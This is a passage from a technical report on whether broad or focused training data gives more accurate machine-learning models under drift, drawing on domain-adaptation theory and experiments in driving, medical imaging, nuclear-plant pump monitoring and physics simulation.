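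If the developers instead keep the original 1,000 readings and collect 9,000 more, they lose nothing in the first state. If they replace some of those readings, they lose less when the states share some structure, as in the curve-fitting example, where every reading helped to determine the same three numbers. When comparing focused and broad data, it is therefore important to check whether the broad set replaced the focused examples or added to them.

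Even with a fixed budget, copying the expected operating mix is often not the best choice. Take the earlier station, which at first spends 5% of its time at low power, and suppose that its model learns full and low power separately and that they are equally noisy. The average squared error at deployment, as a multiple of the noise variance, is

0.95 / (number of full-power readings) + 0.05 / (number of low-power readings).

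With 950 full-power and 50 low-power readings, the matched mix, the average squared error is 0.0020. The best division of 1,000 readings, about 813 and 187, lowers it to 0.0014. The full-power squared error rises by 17%, but the low-power one falls by 73%, because the first few extra readings of a rare state reduce error far more than the last few of a common one. Any low-power share between 5% and 50% gives a lower average than the matched mix. Reducing the low-power share below 5% raises the average, which triples with 990 and 10 readings.

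*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) summarises a similar but more general result from Medvedev and colleagues (2025), that training on mismatched proportions almost always improves test performance. This undermines the assumption that the most accurate model on the first day is always the one whose training data matches that day's conditions. Too much breadth can still reduce accuracy. In the pump example, a 90% share of low-power readings would be much worse than 5%.

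Dai and Zheng also explain how conditions can compete for space inside a model. Their theory concerns large models trained on a mixture of sources such as code, mathematics and English. It treats knowledge as a collection of separate skills, some common and some rare, and assumes that a model with capacity N learns the N most useful ones. For a single source, the error left over from the skills it has not learned is

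c × N^(−b),

where c is the cost of a missing skill and b reflects how quickly skills become rarer. If two equally important sources had no skills in common, each would get half the capacity, and the error on each would rise by a factor of 2^b, or 41% when b is 0.5. Doubling the capacity would cancel the increase. In practice, Dai and Zheng expect sources to share most of their basic skills and to compete mainly over specialised ones.

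Their equations fitted measured losses better than earlier formulas, but those losses came from models very different from a pump classifier with four inputs. Such a classifier may have plenty of capacity but too little data. A larger network can fix a shortage of capacity but not a shortage of fault examples.

### Sources that disagree about the right answer

Suppose two plants use the same type of pressure transmitter to measure the pressure in a water pipe. At Plant A the transmitter is level with the pipe. At Plant B it is two metres lower, so the water in the connecting tube adds about 0.2 bar to the reading. A model has to estimate the true pipe pressure from the reading x, and a reference gauge on the pipe supplies the labels. The correct answer is x at Plant A and x − 0.2 at Plant B.

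If the two plants supply equal numbers of examples over the same range of pressures, the model with the smallest squared error predicts x − 0.1, which is wrong by 0.1 bar at both plants. More examples or a more flexible model would not help, because the correct answer for the same reading differs between the plants. A model trained only at Plant A would have no error there and an error of 0.2 bar at Plant B.

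Telling the model which plant each reading comes from removes the conflict. It can then learn

pressure = x − 0.2 × (1 if the reading is from Plant B, 0 if it is from Plant A),

which is exact at both. This does not help at Plant C, where the transmitter is five metres below the pipe and the offset is 0.5 bar. The model has no setting for Plant C. If its software treats every plant other than B as A, the answer will be wrong by 0.5 bar, slightly worse than the 0.4 bar error of the model that averaged the two plants.

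The developers could instead record the cause of the difference. With the transmitter's depth below the pipe as an input, in metres, the two original plants are enough to establish

pressure = x − 0.1 × depth,

which is also right at Plant C. This works because the offset really is proportional to depth, and because somebody knew that depth was worth recording. When the cause is unknown, data from many plants at least shows how much offsets vary. If the offsets of different plants have a standard deviation of s, a model trained on k plants and used at a new one has a typical error of

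s × √(1 + 1/k).

That is 1.41s after one plant and 1.05s after ten, but it never falls below s. The first few extra plants provide most of the reduction, and only measurements at the new plant can remove what remains.

A flexible model may also infer the plant's identity without being given it. If Plant A always runs near 60 bar and Plant B near 70, the model can use the pressure reading to tell them apart and apply the right correction to each. But if Plant A's pressure rose to 70 bar, the model would apply Plant B's correction there. Adelard describes a similar failure in medicine, where a model meant to find anomalies in X-ray images could instead learn to recognise the name of the hospital that submitted most of the positive examples.

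The same sensor reading can imply different chances of a fault at two plants, even if their instruments and machines behave identically, if faults are more common at one of them. At the two fault rates used earlier, the same vibration pattern meant a 15% or a 67% chance of a fault. If developers pool equal amounts of data from two such plants, the model will learn a chance of about 51%, which is far too high for one plant and too low for the other. The correction for outcome-mix shift also works here if developers apply it to each plant separately.

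### How much weight to give other plants' data

Developers usually have some data from the plant where the model will work and much more from elsewhere. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how the two should be combined for a model that sorts inputs into two classes. They call the place of use the target and the origin of the other data the source. Training minimises a weighted average of the two error rates:

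α × (error rate on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error rate on source examples).

An α of 1 ignores the source data, and an α of 0 ignores the target data. The researchers proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's error rate at the target is no more than

E\* + 4 × √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) × √((2d log(2(m + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) / m) + 2(1 − α) × A,

where

A = ½ × distance + 4 × √((2d log(2m′) + log(8/δ)) / m′) + λ.

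| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E\* | The lowest target error rate that any model of the chosen type can reach |
| m | The total number of labelled examples |
| β | The share of those examples that come from the target |
| d | The flexibility of the model type, measured by its VC dimension: the largest number of points that such models can divide into two classes in every possible way |
| δ | The probability that the bound fails |
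| distance | An estimate of how differently inputs are distributed at source and target. It is twice the largest difference, between the two places, in how often any two models of this type disagree |
| m′ | The number of unlabelled examples from each place used to estimate the distance |
| λ | The smallest sum of source and target error rates that one model can achieve |

The middle term of the bound accounts for error from limited data. It is smallest when α equals β, so that every example counts equally. The last term accounts for error from using data from somewhere else, and it disappears when α is 1. The two-plant problem is reflected in λ, which is large if no single model suits both places, even when their inputs look identical.

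The best α depends on the number of target examples and on the ratio d/A². With at least d/A² target examples, the bound is lowest when training ignores the source data completely, however much of it there is. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated this with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which puts the switch at about 3,130 target examples. For 10,000 source examples, their formula gives these weights:

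| Target examples | Best weight on target data (α) |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 2,500 | 0.73 |
| 3,000 | 0.94 |
| 3,130 or more | 1 |

With 1,000 target examples, each one should count nearly four times as much as a source example. The number of target examples the developers need before they can do without the source data rises rapidly as the distance between source and target shrinks. If A were half as large, they would need about 12,500. A more flexible model also raises this number, because it needs more examples to learn from.

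The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so the weight that minimises this limit may not minimise the error itself. The researchers tested the formula by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as the sources. They had too little data for the limit to give meaningful error rates, but the weights that minimised a simplified version of it also produced low measured error. Reviews of products more distant from clothing were less useful as sources.

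To estimate the distance, they trained a second classifier to tell source reviews from target reviews. The more easily it could separate them, the greater the distance. Plant engineers could do the same with unlabelled sensor readings. Measuring λ, however, requires labelled data from the target. The researchers assumed that λ was negligible for product reviews, where "excellent" is praise for either a book or a toaster. That assumption would be much riskier for vibration readings from different designs of pump.

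Several sources together can also resemble the target better than any one of them. If one station always runs at full power and another always at low power, neither matches a station that spends 30% of its time at low power, but a 70/30 mixture of their data might. Ben-David and colleagues derived a second bound for this case, using the distance from the target to the mixture as a whole. This bound requires one model to perform well on both the mixture and the target.

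All of these results assume that the target stays the same. With 5,000 examples from a plant's first year, following the bound might mean ignoring all other data, and that could work well in the second year. But the bound does not cover the eighth year, when the plant may resemble one of the discarded sources more closely than it resembles the plant of the first year. Developers who want a model to last would have to define the target as the mix of conditions they expect over the model's whole life, and they may have no data from the later years.

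### How correct extra data can make a model worse

In the cases so far, broad data reduced accuracy because the model was too simple, the data too sparse or the sources inconsistent. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found that adding correctly labelled examples can increase ordinary error even when none of these problems is present. Their model could represent the true relation exactly, the labels had no noise, and they added examples without removing any.

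Their simplest case has three inputs, which could be a pump's load, oil temperature and room temperature. Suppose the pump's bearing warms with load and by 1°C for every 1°C rise in oil temperature, while room temperature has no effect. The training data contains a single record, in which only the load differs from normal. Many models fit this record, and the training program picks the one with the smallest coefficients. That model has the correct coefficient for load and zero for the other two inputs.

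The developers then add a second, correctly labeled record in which the oil, the room and the bearing are all 1°C warmer than normal. But the smallest coefficients that fit it are 0.5 for the oil and 0.5 for the room, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². The model now underestimates the effect of the oil and assigns the room an effect it does not have.

Whether this increases the error depends on how the plant normally runs. Suppose that oil and room temperatures vary independently, with a variance of 1 for the oil and 10 for the room. The average squared error before and after is

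before: 1² × 1 + 0² × 10 = 1

after: 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75.

In this example, adding the extra record increases the error whenever the room's variance is more than three times the oil's. Raghunathan and colleagues give several conditions that rule out such an increase. One is that all the inputs vary equally and independently in normal operation. Another is that the combined data is varied enough to determine every coefficient. The extra record adds a little variation in only one combination of inputs. A third record, with only the room warmer, would meet the second condition and reduce the error to zero.

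Adversarial training for image recognition adds images to the training data that have been slightly altered to fool the model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this raised accuracy on altered images from 0.8% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 95.2% to 87.3%. The drop in accuracy on ordinary images shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that it came from a shortage of data and would disappear with enough of it. Adding rotated and shifted images instead raised accuracy on ordinary images slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

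Unlabelled data can also reduce the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. In robust self-training, developers train an ordinary model, use it to label many unlabelled inputs, and then train a second model on the original examples, the newly labelled ones and altered versions of both. The first model's labels keep the second model close to it on ordinary inputs, while the altered inputs make the second model more robust. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for a noise-free linear model with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model is never worse than the first on ordinary inputs. With neural networks and 500,000 unlabelled images, the second model's accuracy was 91.8% on ordinary images and 58.5% on altered ones. Both figures were higher than with plain adversarial training, but accuracy on ordinary images was still below the first model's 95.2%.

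Industrial plants record far more readings than anyone labels, so a method that uses unlabelled data could suit them. The image results are weaker evidence of how much accuracy a plant could lose, because a deliberately deceptive photograph is very different from a year of low-power operation. The oil-temperature example also shows that the effect depends heavily on exactly which data the developers add.

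### Whether enough capacity and data remove the conflict

These results support a strong argument that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Suppose the correct answer depends only on inputs the model receives, the model is flexible enough to represent that relation, and there are plenty of training examples from every condition. The best answer to each input is then the same whatever the mix of conditions in the training data. A broad data set and a focused one therefore lead to the same answers wherever both have enough examples, and the broad one also covers conditions that the focused one leaves out.

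*When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyses ridge regression, a form of linear fitting that discourages large coefficients, and finds that n samples from a shifted distribution can be more informative about the target than n samples from the target itself. This happens when the shifted samples contain more variation in the fine details of the relation, which target samples reveal only faintly. The wide readings in the noisy curve-fitting example had a similar advantage. If the shifted samples contain less of that variation, developers need polynomially more of them to gain anything, meaning that the number required grows faster than n, perhaps as n^1.5. Broad data is therefore most valuable when it varies the parts of the relation that normal operation leaves nearly constant.

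Developers rarely know whether the argument's assumptions hold. A model can look flexible enough because nobody has tested it outside the usual range. The inputs can look complete because the missing one, such as the depth of a transmitter, never changed at the original plant. A nuclear plant's fault records are also unlikely to contain plenty of examples from every condition. When data is limited, broader training data usually still reduces accuracy somewhat. For instance, in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) derive error limits in which methods designed to withstand drift become less sensitive to it but incur a penalty for their caution.

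When broader training data lowers accuracy, developers can look for the cause. If the model also fits its own training data badly, it may be too simple, or the sources may disagree. If its errors fall steadily as examples are added, it probably needs more data. If adding the plant's identity as an input improves the results, the sources probably disagree, and the next step is to find out how they differ. Each of these problems has its own remedy, but narrowing the data hides them all until the plant changes.

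### What breadth cannot cover

Broad training data helps with the conditions it covers, and sometimes with conditions between them. It cannot prepare a model for a change in the relation between readings and correct diagnoses if the data has no examples of that change. If the new bearings in the earlier example reversed the correct diagnosis for 20% of readings, a model that had learned the old relation perfectly would misdiagnose all of that 20%. Adding records from ten more stations with the old bearings would only increase the model's confidence in those wrong diagnoses.

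The simplest bound from Ben-David and colleagues has a separate term for this kind of change. The error at the target is at most the error at the source, plus the difference between the two distributions of inputs, plus the average disagreement between the two sets of correct answers. More varied readings can reduce the difference in inputs, but they do not change the disagreement between the correct answers.

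If some stations have already fitted the new bearings, however, their records contain both relations, and the model can learn which one applies as long as the type of bearing is among its inputs. A change of bearing at the developers' own station then becomes an input shift that the training data covers. If nobody recorded the type of bearing, the same records would reproduce the problem of Plants A and B, and the model would average the old diagnosis with the new one. For a bearing that no station has fitted yet, developers would need test-rig results, a reliable physical model or fresh labels from the first pumps to receive it.

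## What experiments have measured

The calculations above show how broader training data can reduce accuracy, but not how much accuracy real models lose. Researchers have measured this in driving, medicine, pump maintenance and simulated physics. Some added new training conditions, some changed the mix of existing ones, and some started from a model that someone else had trained on a very large data set, so their results apply to slightly different choices. Only two of the studies below used data from nuclear plants.

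### Driving in unfamiliar conditions

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained neural networks to drive a car from camera images. They tested the networks in VISTA, a simulator that builds realistic scenes from recordings of real drives. The tests were closed-loop, meaning each steering command changes the next camera image. A small error can push the car towards the edge of its lane, where the view is less familiar and the next error may be larger.

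They described each environment by five factors:

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Scene | Rural, urban |
| Season | Spring, summer, autumn, winter |
| Weather | Dry, rain, snow |
| Time | Day, night |
| Other road users | Cars, animals |

These values give 96 combinations. The researchers tested a selection of those the simulator could produce and grouped the tests by how many factors differed from the training data. For a model trained on summer days on dry rural roads with cars, testing at night changes one factor, and testing at night on urban roads changes two.

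Moving from rural to urban roads reduced performance by about 31% on average, and so did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and rain reduced it by 7%. Combining urban roads with night driving caused an average drop of 29%, slightly less than either change alone, whereas moving from spring to summer and from day to night together caused a drop of 81%. A developer therefore can't predict the combined effect of two entries in a drift register by adding their separate effects.

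To study broader training data, the researchers trained one model on rural summer days, a second on rural summer days and nights, and a third on rural summer days and nights plus urban summer days. The table gives some of their success rates, which are for dry summer days with cars unless it states otherwise.

| Test condition | One training environment | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural (the original condition) | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
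| Urban | 60.6% | 70.1% | Used in training |
| Urban, night | 84.8% | 89.2% | Not reported |
| Urban, rain | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Urban, animals | 63.6% | Not reported | 87.5% |
| Rural, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Rural, autumn, animals | 99.2% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Rural, winter, snow | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

Both models have scores for 12 conditions that neither trained on. Adding the second environment improved performance on five of these and worsened it on seven, and the average fell slightly, from 90.5% to 90.1%. The most striking improvement from the second environment was on urban roads, where performance rose from 60.6% to 70.1% even though neither model had trained on any. Performance with animals on rural roads at night fell by 5.4 points, even though the new night-time data had brought that condition one factor closer to the training data.

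Adding urban roads had a clearer effect. The third model scored 11.6 points higher on average than the first in four urban conditions that neither had trained on, and 1.3 points lower in eight rural ones. This is close to the trade-off Adelard describes, although the gain was much larger than the loss.

Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The researchers ran 100 tests per environment, each lasting at most 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or just under seven seconds. If they had scored each test as a pass or a fail, chance could have moved a score near 60% by about 10 points either way, and a score near 98% by two or three. Partial credit for distance covered, or repeated runs, would narrow these margins, but the researchers report no margins for these scores.

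The urban daytime result is also odd, because the first model did much better on urban roads in rain or at night than on dry urban roads by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges easier to see at night, but this would not explain the result for rain. The low score on dry urban roads may partly reflect something peculiar to those recordings, in which case the improvement from 60.6% to 70.1% is weak evidence about urban driving in general.

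The researchers also don't state how many recorded drives went into each of the three training sets. If the total was constant, the second and third models had fewer examples of the original condition, which could explain why they performed slightly worse there. If drives were added for each new environment, some of the gains could have come from the extra data.

A separate experiment on data volume has a similar problem. Mallak and Maalouf report that increasing the number of recorded drives from five to 14 raised average performance in unfamiliar conditions by 11.8 points, but the five drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. Average performance was 52.4% with five summer drives and 57.2% with 14, a gain of only 4.8 points within one season. A model trained on a single autumn drive scored 51.5%, well above the 45.4% from five spring drives. In this experiment, the choice of drives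 mattered at least as much as their number.

A model trained on five winter drives in snow scored 98.0% when one factor changed from its training conditions, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on five summer drives. When two factors changed, the winter model scored 49.1% and the summer model 50.0%. The one-change tests differ between the models, because a test that is one change from winter may be several changes from summer. The 98.0% could therefore reflect easier tests as well as better training data.

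The largest gain came from pretrained encoders. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into numbers describing what it contains. Mallak and Maalouf took encoders that other developers had trained on very large image collections, froze them, and trained only a small driving network on their outputs. Pretrained encoders raised average performance in unfamiliar conditions from 57.2% to between 84.0% and 88.5%. The network without a pretrained encoder scored 100% in the original condition, 63.3% when one factor changed and 49.4% when three did. The network with BLIP-2, the best of the encoders, scored between 87% and 90% whether one, two or three factors changed.

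With BLIP-2, the score in the original condition stayed at 100%, but each image took about 2.4 seconds to process, compared with 0.017 seconds without it. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 33 metres in 2.4 seconds. The other two encoders took roughly 0.04 and 0.07 seconds. The comparison of one, two and three training environments used BLIP-2, so all three models already drew on very broad data. A model trained from scratch might lose or gain considerably more from an added environment.

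### Accuracy as the data gets older

Holzinger and Colletti studied changes that had happened over time, whereas the driving tests change conditions on purpose. They used a temporal drift matrix, a table in which each row is a model trained on all data up to a certain date and each column is a test period. For a pump model, the 2022 row would contain the scores of a model trained on all data up to the end of 2022 and tested separately on each year from 2018 to 2026.

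Three averages summarise the matrix:

- **Same-period score:** the average score on held-back data from the last period in each model's training data.
- **Future score:** the average score on all periods after each model's training data ends.
- **Decay:** the same-period score minus the future score.

Experiments with this method used portraits from American high-school yearbooks, product reviews on Amazon and abstracts of scientific papers. The models had to predict a student's sex, a reviewer's star rating and a paper's subject. None of these tasks is safety-critical, but the yearbooks are useful because they span 1905 to 2013, a far longer period than most industrial records cover.

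Selected results for the yearbooks are as follows.

| Model | Same-period score | Future score | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
| ConvNeXt-S, the most accurate frozen encoder | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 points |
| DINOv3-S, the steadiest frozen encoder | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
| Small network with no built-in sense of image layout | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |

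A convolutional network detects small local patterns anywhere in an image. Holzinger and Colletti found that these networks were the most accurate at first but degraded fastest, while frozen pretrained encoders declined more gradually. They argue that the details that best distinguish male from female portraits in one period, such as hairstyles, are also the first to stop distinguishing them. They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust after deployment.

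In the same results, however, the large convolutional network was still the most accurate model in later years. Its future score of 79.0% is nearly as high as the best frozen encoder's same-period score. Measuring decay can also make weak models look stable, because random guessing scores 50% on this task and a model that starts near 50% has little accuracy to lose. The convolutional network kept 68% of its margin over guessing and DINOv3-S kept 50%, so the convolutional network was more stable by this measure despite its larger decay.

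The steadier decline of the frozen encoders is also an average over many training dates and does not hold for all of them. Among models trained on data up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional networks 16.7. Of the 21 models trained on data up to 1978, 18 did better on later portraits than on portraits from 1978. The effect of age depends heavily on which years a model was trained on and which years come next.

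The product reviews are a clearer case of an accurate model becoming worse than a steadier one. The score is the average squared error, with each star rating weighted equally, so lower is better. One network read the words of each review in order, and a simpler one ignored word order.

| Training data up to | Network | Same-period error | Future error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2014 | Reads words in order | 0.790 | 1.073 |
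| First half of 2014 | Ignores order | 0.836 | 0.972 |
| First half of 2017 | Reads words in order | 0.644 | 0.765 |
| First half of 2017 | Ignores order | 0.724 | 0.810 |

The network that was initially more accurate became the less accurate one when trained on only six months of data, but remained more accurate when trained on three and a half years. This fits the idea that a longer record helps a flexible model avoid relying on temporary patterns, but it is not proof, because the models trained on data up to 2017 were also tested on fewer later years.

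The results on the abstracts give little reason to choose a model for its stability on other data. Most models lost between two and four points on the abstracts. DeBERTa-v3, a frozen language encoder that decayed least on the reviews, lost 6.5 points, the second-largest loss of any model.

Holzinger and Colletti used the same history for every model in a given row, so they compared types of model rather than focused and broad training data. Their results bear on Adelard's trade-off mainly through the pretrained encoders, whose original training data was very broad. A developer needs to know how accurate a model is likely to be just before its next replacement. On the yearbooks, a developer who chose the model with the smallest decay would usually have chosen the less accurate one.

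### Data from a second hospital

Medical researchers often combine data from several hospitals, hoping the model will work in more places. Compton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays. In 43% of the settings they tried, a model trained on two hospitals was less accurate for its worst-served group of patients than a model trained on one. This happened even though the test patients came from both hospitals, so adding the second hospital's data made the training data more like the test data.

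The researchers attribute this to marks and other image features that reveal which hospital took an X-ray, the kind of shortcut that Adelard describes. Suppose 40% of Hospital A's X-rays show pneumonia but only 5% of Hospital B's do. A model that can recognise the hospital will predict pneumonia more readily for A than for B. This may improve its average score, but it will miss more of the sick patients at B and wrongly flag more of the healthy patients at A. A model trained at one hospital cannot learn this shortcut because all its training images come from that hospital.

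Developers can try to remove the shortcut by giving each hospital the same proportion of sick patients in the training data. Compton and colleagues found that this helped in some cases but not others. If developers balance the data by discarding images, they also lose some of the benefit of the larger data set.

### Transfer between pumps and plants

The closest nuclear evidence comes from work by Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with the utility PSEG. The researchers studied the pumps that send cooling water through the condensers at two plants, Salem, which has two reactors, and Hope Creek, which has one. Salem draws this water from the Delaware River, and grass and debris can block the waterboxes through which it enters the condenser.

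Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, trained models to recognise this fouling at Salem. They divided the pumps into six pairs, three at each reactor, then trained models on some pairs and tested them on the others, using every possible combination. The inputs included temperatures, the ages of the pump and its motor, and the week of the year. The table gives the median recall, which is normally the proportion of real faults that a model detects.

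| Model | Trained on five groups | Trained on one group |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Single decision tree | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Bayesian classifier | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Four of the six models did better when trained on five groups and two did better when trained on one, but the researchers saw no significant differences as the number of groups changed. Even the neural network trained on a single group detected most of the fouling on pumps it had not seen, so narrow training data did not seriously limit detection here.

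The pumps may have been very similar, since they draw water from the same river at the same site. The comparison also mixes the effects of variety and volume, because each group supplied between 1,159 and 3,824 examples of fouling, whereas any five together supplied more than 10,000. Recall does not measure false alarms, so a model that labelled every reading as fouled would score 1.00. The table does not compare the two kinds of training set on the pumps that supplied the data, so it gives no estimate of any performance lost there by training on broader data.

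Walker and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the ratio of healthy to fouled examples. They trained each model on five groups and tested it on the sixth.

| Model | Equal numbers | Five healthy examples for each fouled one |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Bayesian classifier | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.37 |
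| Single decision tree | 0.98 | 0.00 |

When trained on five healthy examples for each fouled one, the decision tree tended to classify every reading as healthy. The plant's records contained about four healthy readings for each fouled one, so a tree trained on that mix would have missed many more faults than one trained on balanced data. This supports Adelard's suggestion that the developers of a leak detector might deliberately over-represent leaks in the training data. Doing so would probably cause more false alarms, which recall does not measure.

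*Federated-Transfer Learning for Scalable Condition-based Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plant Components* (Manjunatha, Agarwal and Palas, 2022) describes an earlier attempt to combine models without moving data between sites. The researchers trained a separate model on each of the six Salem pump groups and, for the neural networks, averaged the models' parameters into one shared model. This lets companies share what their models have learned while keeping their records private, but the averaged model may differ from one trained on all the records together.

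They also used support vector machines, which separate healthy from unhealthy readings with a boundary. Most scored close to 100% when trained on one group, and combining them reduced accuracy in most cases, though the researchers still considered it acceptable. They took the near-perfect scores as a sign that each model had learned details specific to its own pumps. Such scores on held-back readings from the same pumps could also mean that each model suited its pumps well, in which case combining the models made that fit worse. Combining the neural networks greatly improved performance on the pumps whose individual models had done badly.

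These results suggest that a combined model helps most where local data is weak. It helps less for a pump that already has a good model, and may make predictions for that pump worse if the other pumps behave differently. The smallest group had 1,496 training examples and the largest 8,303, so the benefit of sharing could easily vary within one site.

Manjunatha and colleagues also applied the approach at Hope Creek, where the same fault appears differently in the data. At Salem, one pump's motor current rose from 231 to 245 amps as debris built up in 2018, and the water's temperature rise across the condenser increased from 14°F to 16°F. After a crew cleaned the waterbox, the plant recovered 30 to 40 MW of output. Hope Creek takes its cooling water from a cooling-tower basin and did not record motor current for these pumps. One episode of fouling there raised a pump's discharge pressure from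 the usual 40–41 psi to above 43 psi.

A model that relied mainly on motor current at Salem could not work unchanged at Hope Creek, where motor current was not available. The ages of Hope Creek's pumps and motors were also unavailable, so the researchers' main shared inputs were temperatures and the week of the year. They report that their approach improved predictions overall and reduced overfitting. But broader training data may have another drawback, because developers who can use only the inputs that both plants record may have to give up a sensor that was very informative at one of them.

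### Harder examples for models of physics

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that does not fit a simple trade-off. The study tested large neural networks that forecast how a physical system, such as a wave or a moving fluid, changes over time. Each network received five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten.

The researchers varied how much the system changed between frames and how complex its starting state was. Each factor had three ordinary levels and two extreme ones, giving 25 combinations. Training used only three of these: small changes with a simple start, medium changes with a medium start, and large changes with a complex start. They built three training sets of equal size from these combinations, one weighted towards the simple combination, one split evenly among the three, and one weighted towards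 the complex combination.

The table gives the average error as a fraction of the size of the correct answer, across eight kinds of physics and 20 versions of the networks.

| Test conditions | Mostly simple training data | Evenly divided | Mostly complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| New combinations of ordinary levels | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
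| Extreme rate of change | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
| Extreme starting state | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| Both extreme | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 |

Replacing mostly simple data with mostly complex data reduced the average error in every row. The developers of these networks could therefore have improved average accuracy in unfamiliar conditions without reducing it in familiar ones. However, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions remained. For extreme rates of change, it was 0.196 with mostly simple data and 0.200 with mostly complex data.

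Chu and colleagues also divided each network's error in shifted conditions by its error in familiar ones. For extreme rates of change, the average ratio rose from 4.33 with mostly simple data to 4.98 with mostly complex data. The ratio can rise even when both errors fall, if the error in familiar conditions falls faster, as it did in the table's averages. The ratio is useful for studying what a network has learned, but a plant operator would usually care more about the size of the error.

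The averages hide a trade-off between the training conditions. Compared with the evenly divided data, the mostly complex data reduced error by 9.5% for large changes with a complex start but increased it by 7.6% for small changes with a simple start. Both combinations were in the training data. Because the training sets were the same size, adding complex examples meant removing simple ones. Nearly all of the improvement in familiar conditions came from moving to an even division, and weighting the data further towards complex examples added almost nothing on average.

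All three sets contained the same conditions, so the experiment is evidence about how to divide training data among known conditions, and only indirect evidence about adding new ones. It also used simulated physics, without ageing sensors or mistaken labels.

Pretraining helped much less in this study than in the driving study. This study compared a pretrained network with one of the same size trained from scratch, for each combination of five designs and eight kinds of physics. The pretrained network was worse in 15 of the 40 comparisons. For one design, pretraining reduced error by 38% on one kind of physics and roughly tripled it on another.

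### How the results compare

Pretrained encoders improved driving in unfamiliar conditions without lowering the score in the original condition. On the yearbook portraits, however, they were less accurate than convolutional networks, both in the training period and in later ones. Part of the difference may come from the networks that used the encoders' outputs. In the driving study, a small but flexible network learned from separate descriptions of each part of the image. In the yearbook study, only a single linear layer could adapt to the task, and the portraits were 32 by 32 pixels. The driving score could also hide a small loss, because a test that every model passes can't show small differences between them.

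Adding new conditions to the training data lowered performance in familiar conditions by about one or two points in the driving tests and by an unclear amount for the pumps. None of these studies ran the most direct test of Adelard's claim, which would be to train the same model on equal amounts of focused and broad data and then follow both versions through years of real drift. The mechanisms in the last column are possible explanations, since most of the studies were not designed to separate them.

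| Study and change | Effect in familiar conditions | Effect in shifted conditions | Possible mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallak and Maalouf: add rural nights | 1.7 points lower | 9.5 points higher on urban roads by day; 0.3 lower on average over 12 conditions | Limited capacity or fewer examples per condition; chance may explain part |
| Mallak and Maalouf: add rural nights and urban days | 1.1 points lower | 11.6 points higher on average in four urban conditions; 1.3 lower in eight rural ones | Urban roads share structure; rural roads may receive less capacity or data |
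| Mallak and Maalouf: use the BLIP-2 encoder | Still 100%, but about 140 times slower | 31.3 points higher on average | Pretraining data already covers many conditions |
| Holzinger and Colletti: use a frozen encoder instead of a large convolutional network on portraits | 13 to 27 points lower | 8 to 21 points lower | The only layer that adapts is too simple |
| Compton and colleagues: add a second hospital | Not separated from shifted conditions | Worst-served group did worse in 43% of settings | Model recognises the hospital and uses its disease rate |
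| Walker and colleagues: train a neural network on five pump groups instead of one | Not compared | Recall 0.03 higher on unseen pumps | More data and more variety, which the test does not separate |
| Manjunatha and colleagues: combine models from six pump groups | Lower for most support vector machines; higher for neural networks on weakly modelled pumps | Overall improvement reported | Pumps differ, but those with poor local models gain from the others |
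| Chu and colleagues: replace mostly simple with mostly complex data | Error about 7% lower | Error about 3% to 5% lower | Harder examples are more informative on average, but simple cases lose their share of a fixed total |

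## Choosing the training data

Developers cannot determine from any published experiment whether focused or broad data will suit their own plant, so they have to compare candidate data sets themselves. The better choice may depend on how long the model stays in service and how often technicians recalibrate the sensors.

### Comparing data sets over the model's whole life

Developers first need to decide how long the model must last, counting from the date of the newest training data to the date the next version enters service. If data collection ends in January 2027, approval takes a year, and the next version arrives three years after that, the model must cope with four years of drift. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days in a process plant.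 Updating a safety-related model is likely to take much longer, because Adelard expects almost any change to the data or training process to require complete revalidation. Even presenting the same examples in a different order can significantly change the resulting model.

The drift register lists the changes expected over that period. For each cause, developers need an estimate of the size of the drift at every point in the model's life, including the effect of any resets such as recalibration. Where the rate is uncertain, they can prepare slow, expected and fast versions of the estimate.

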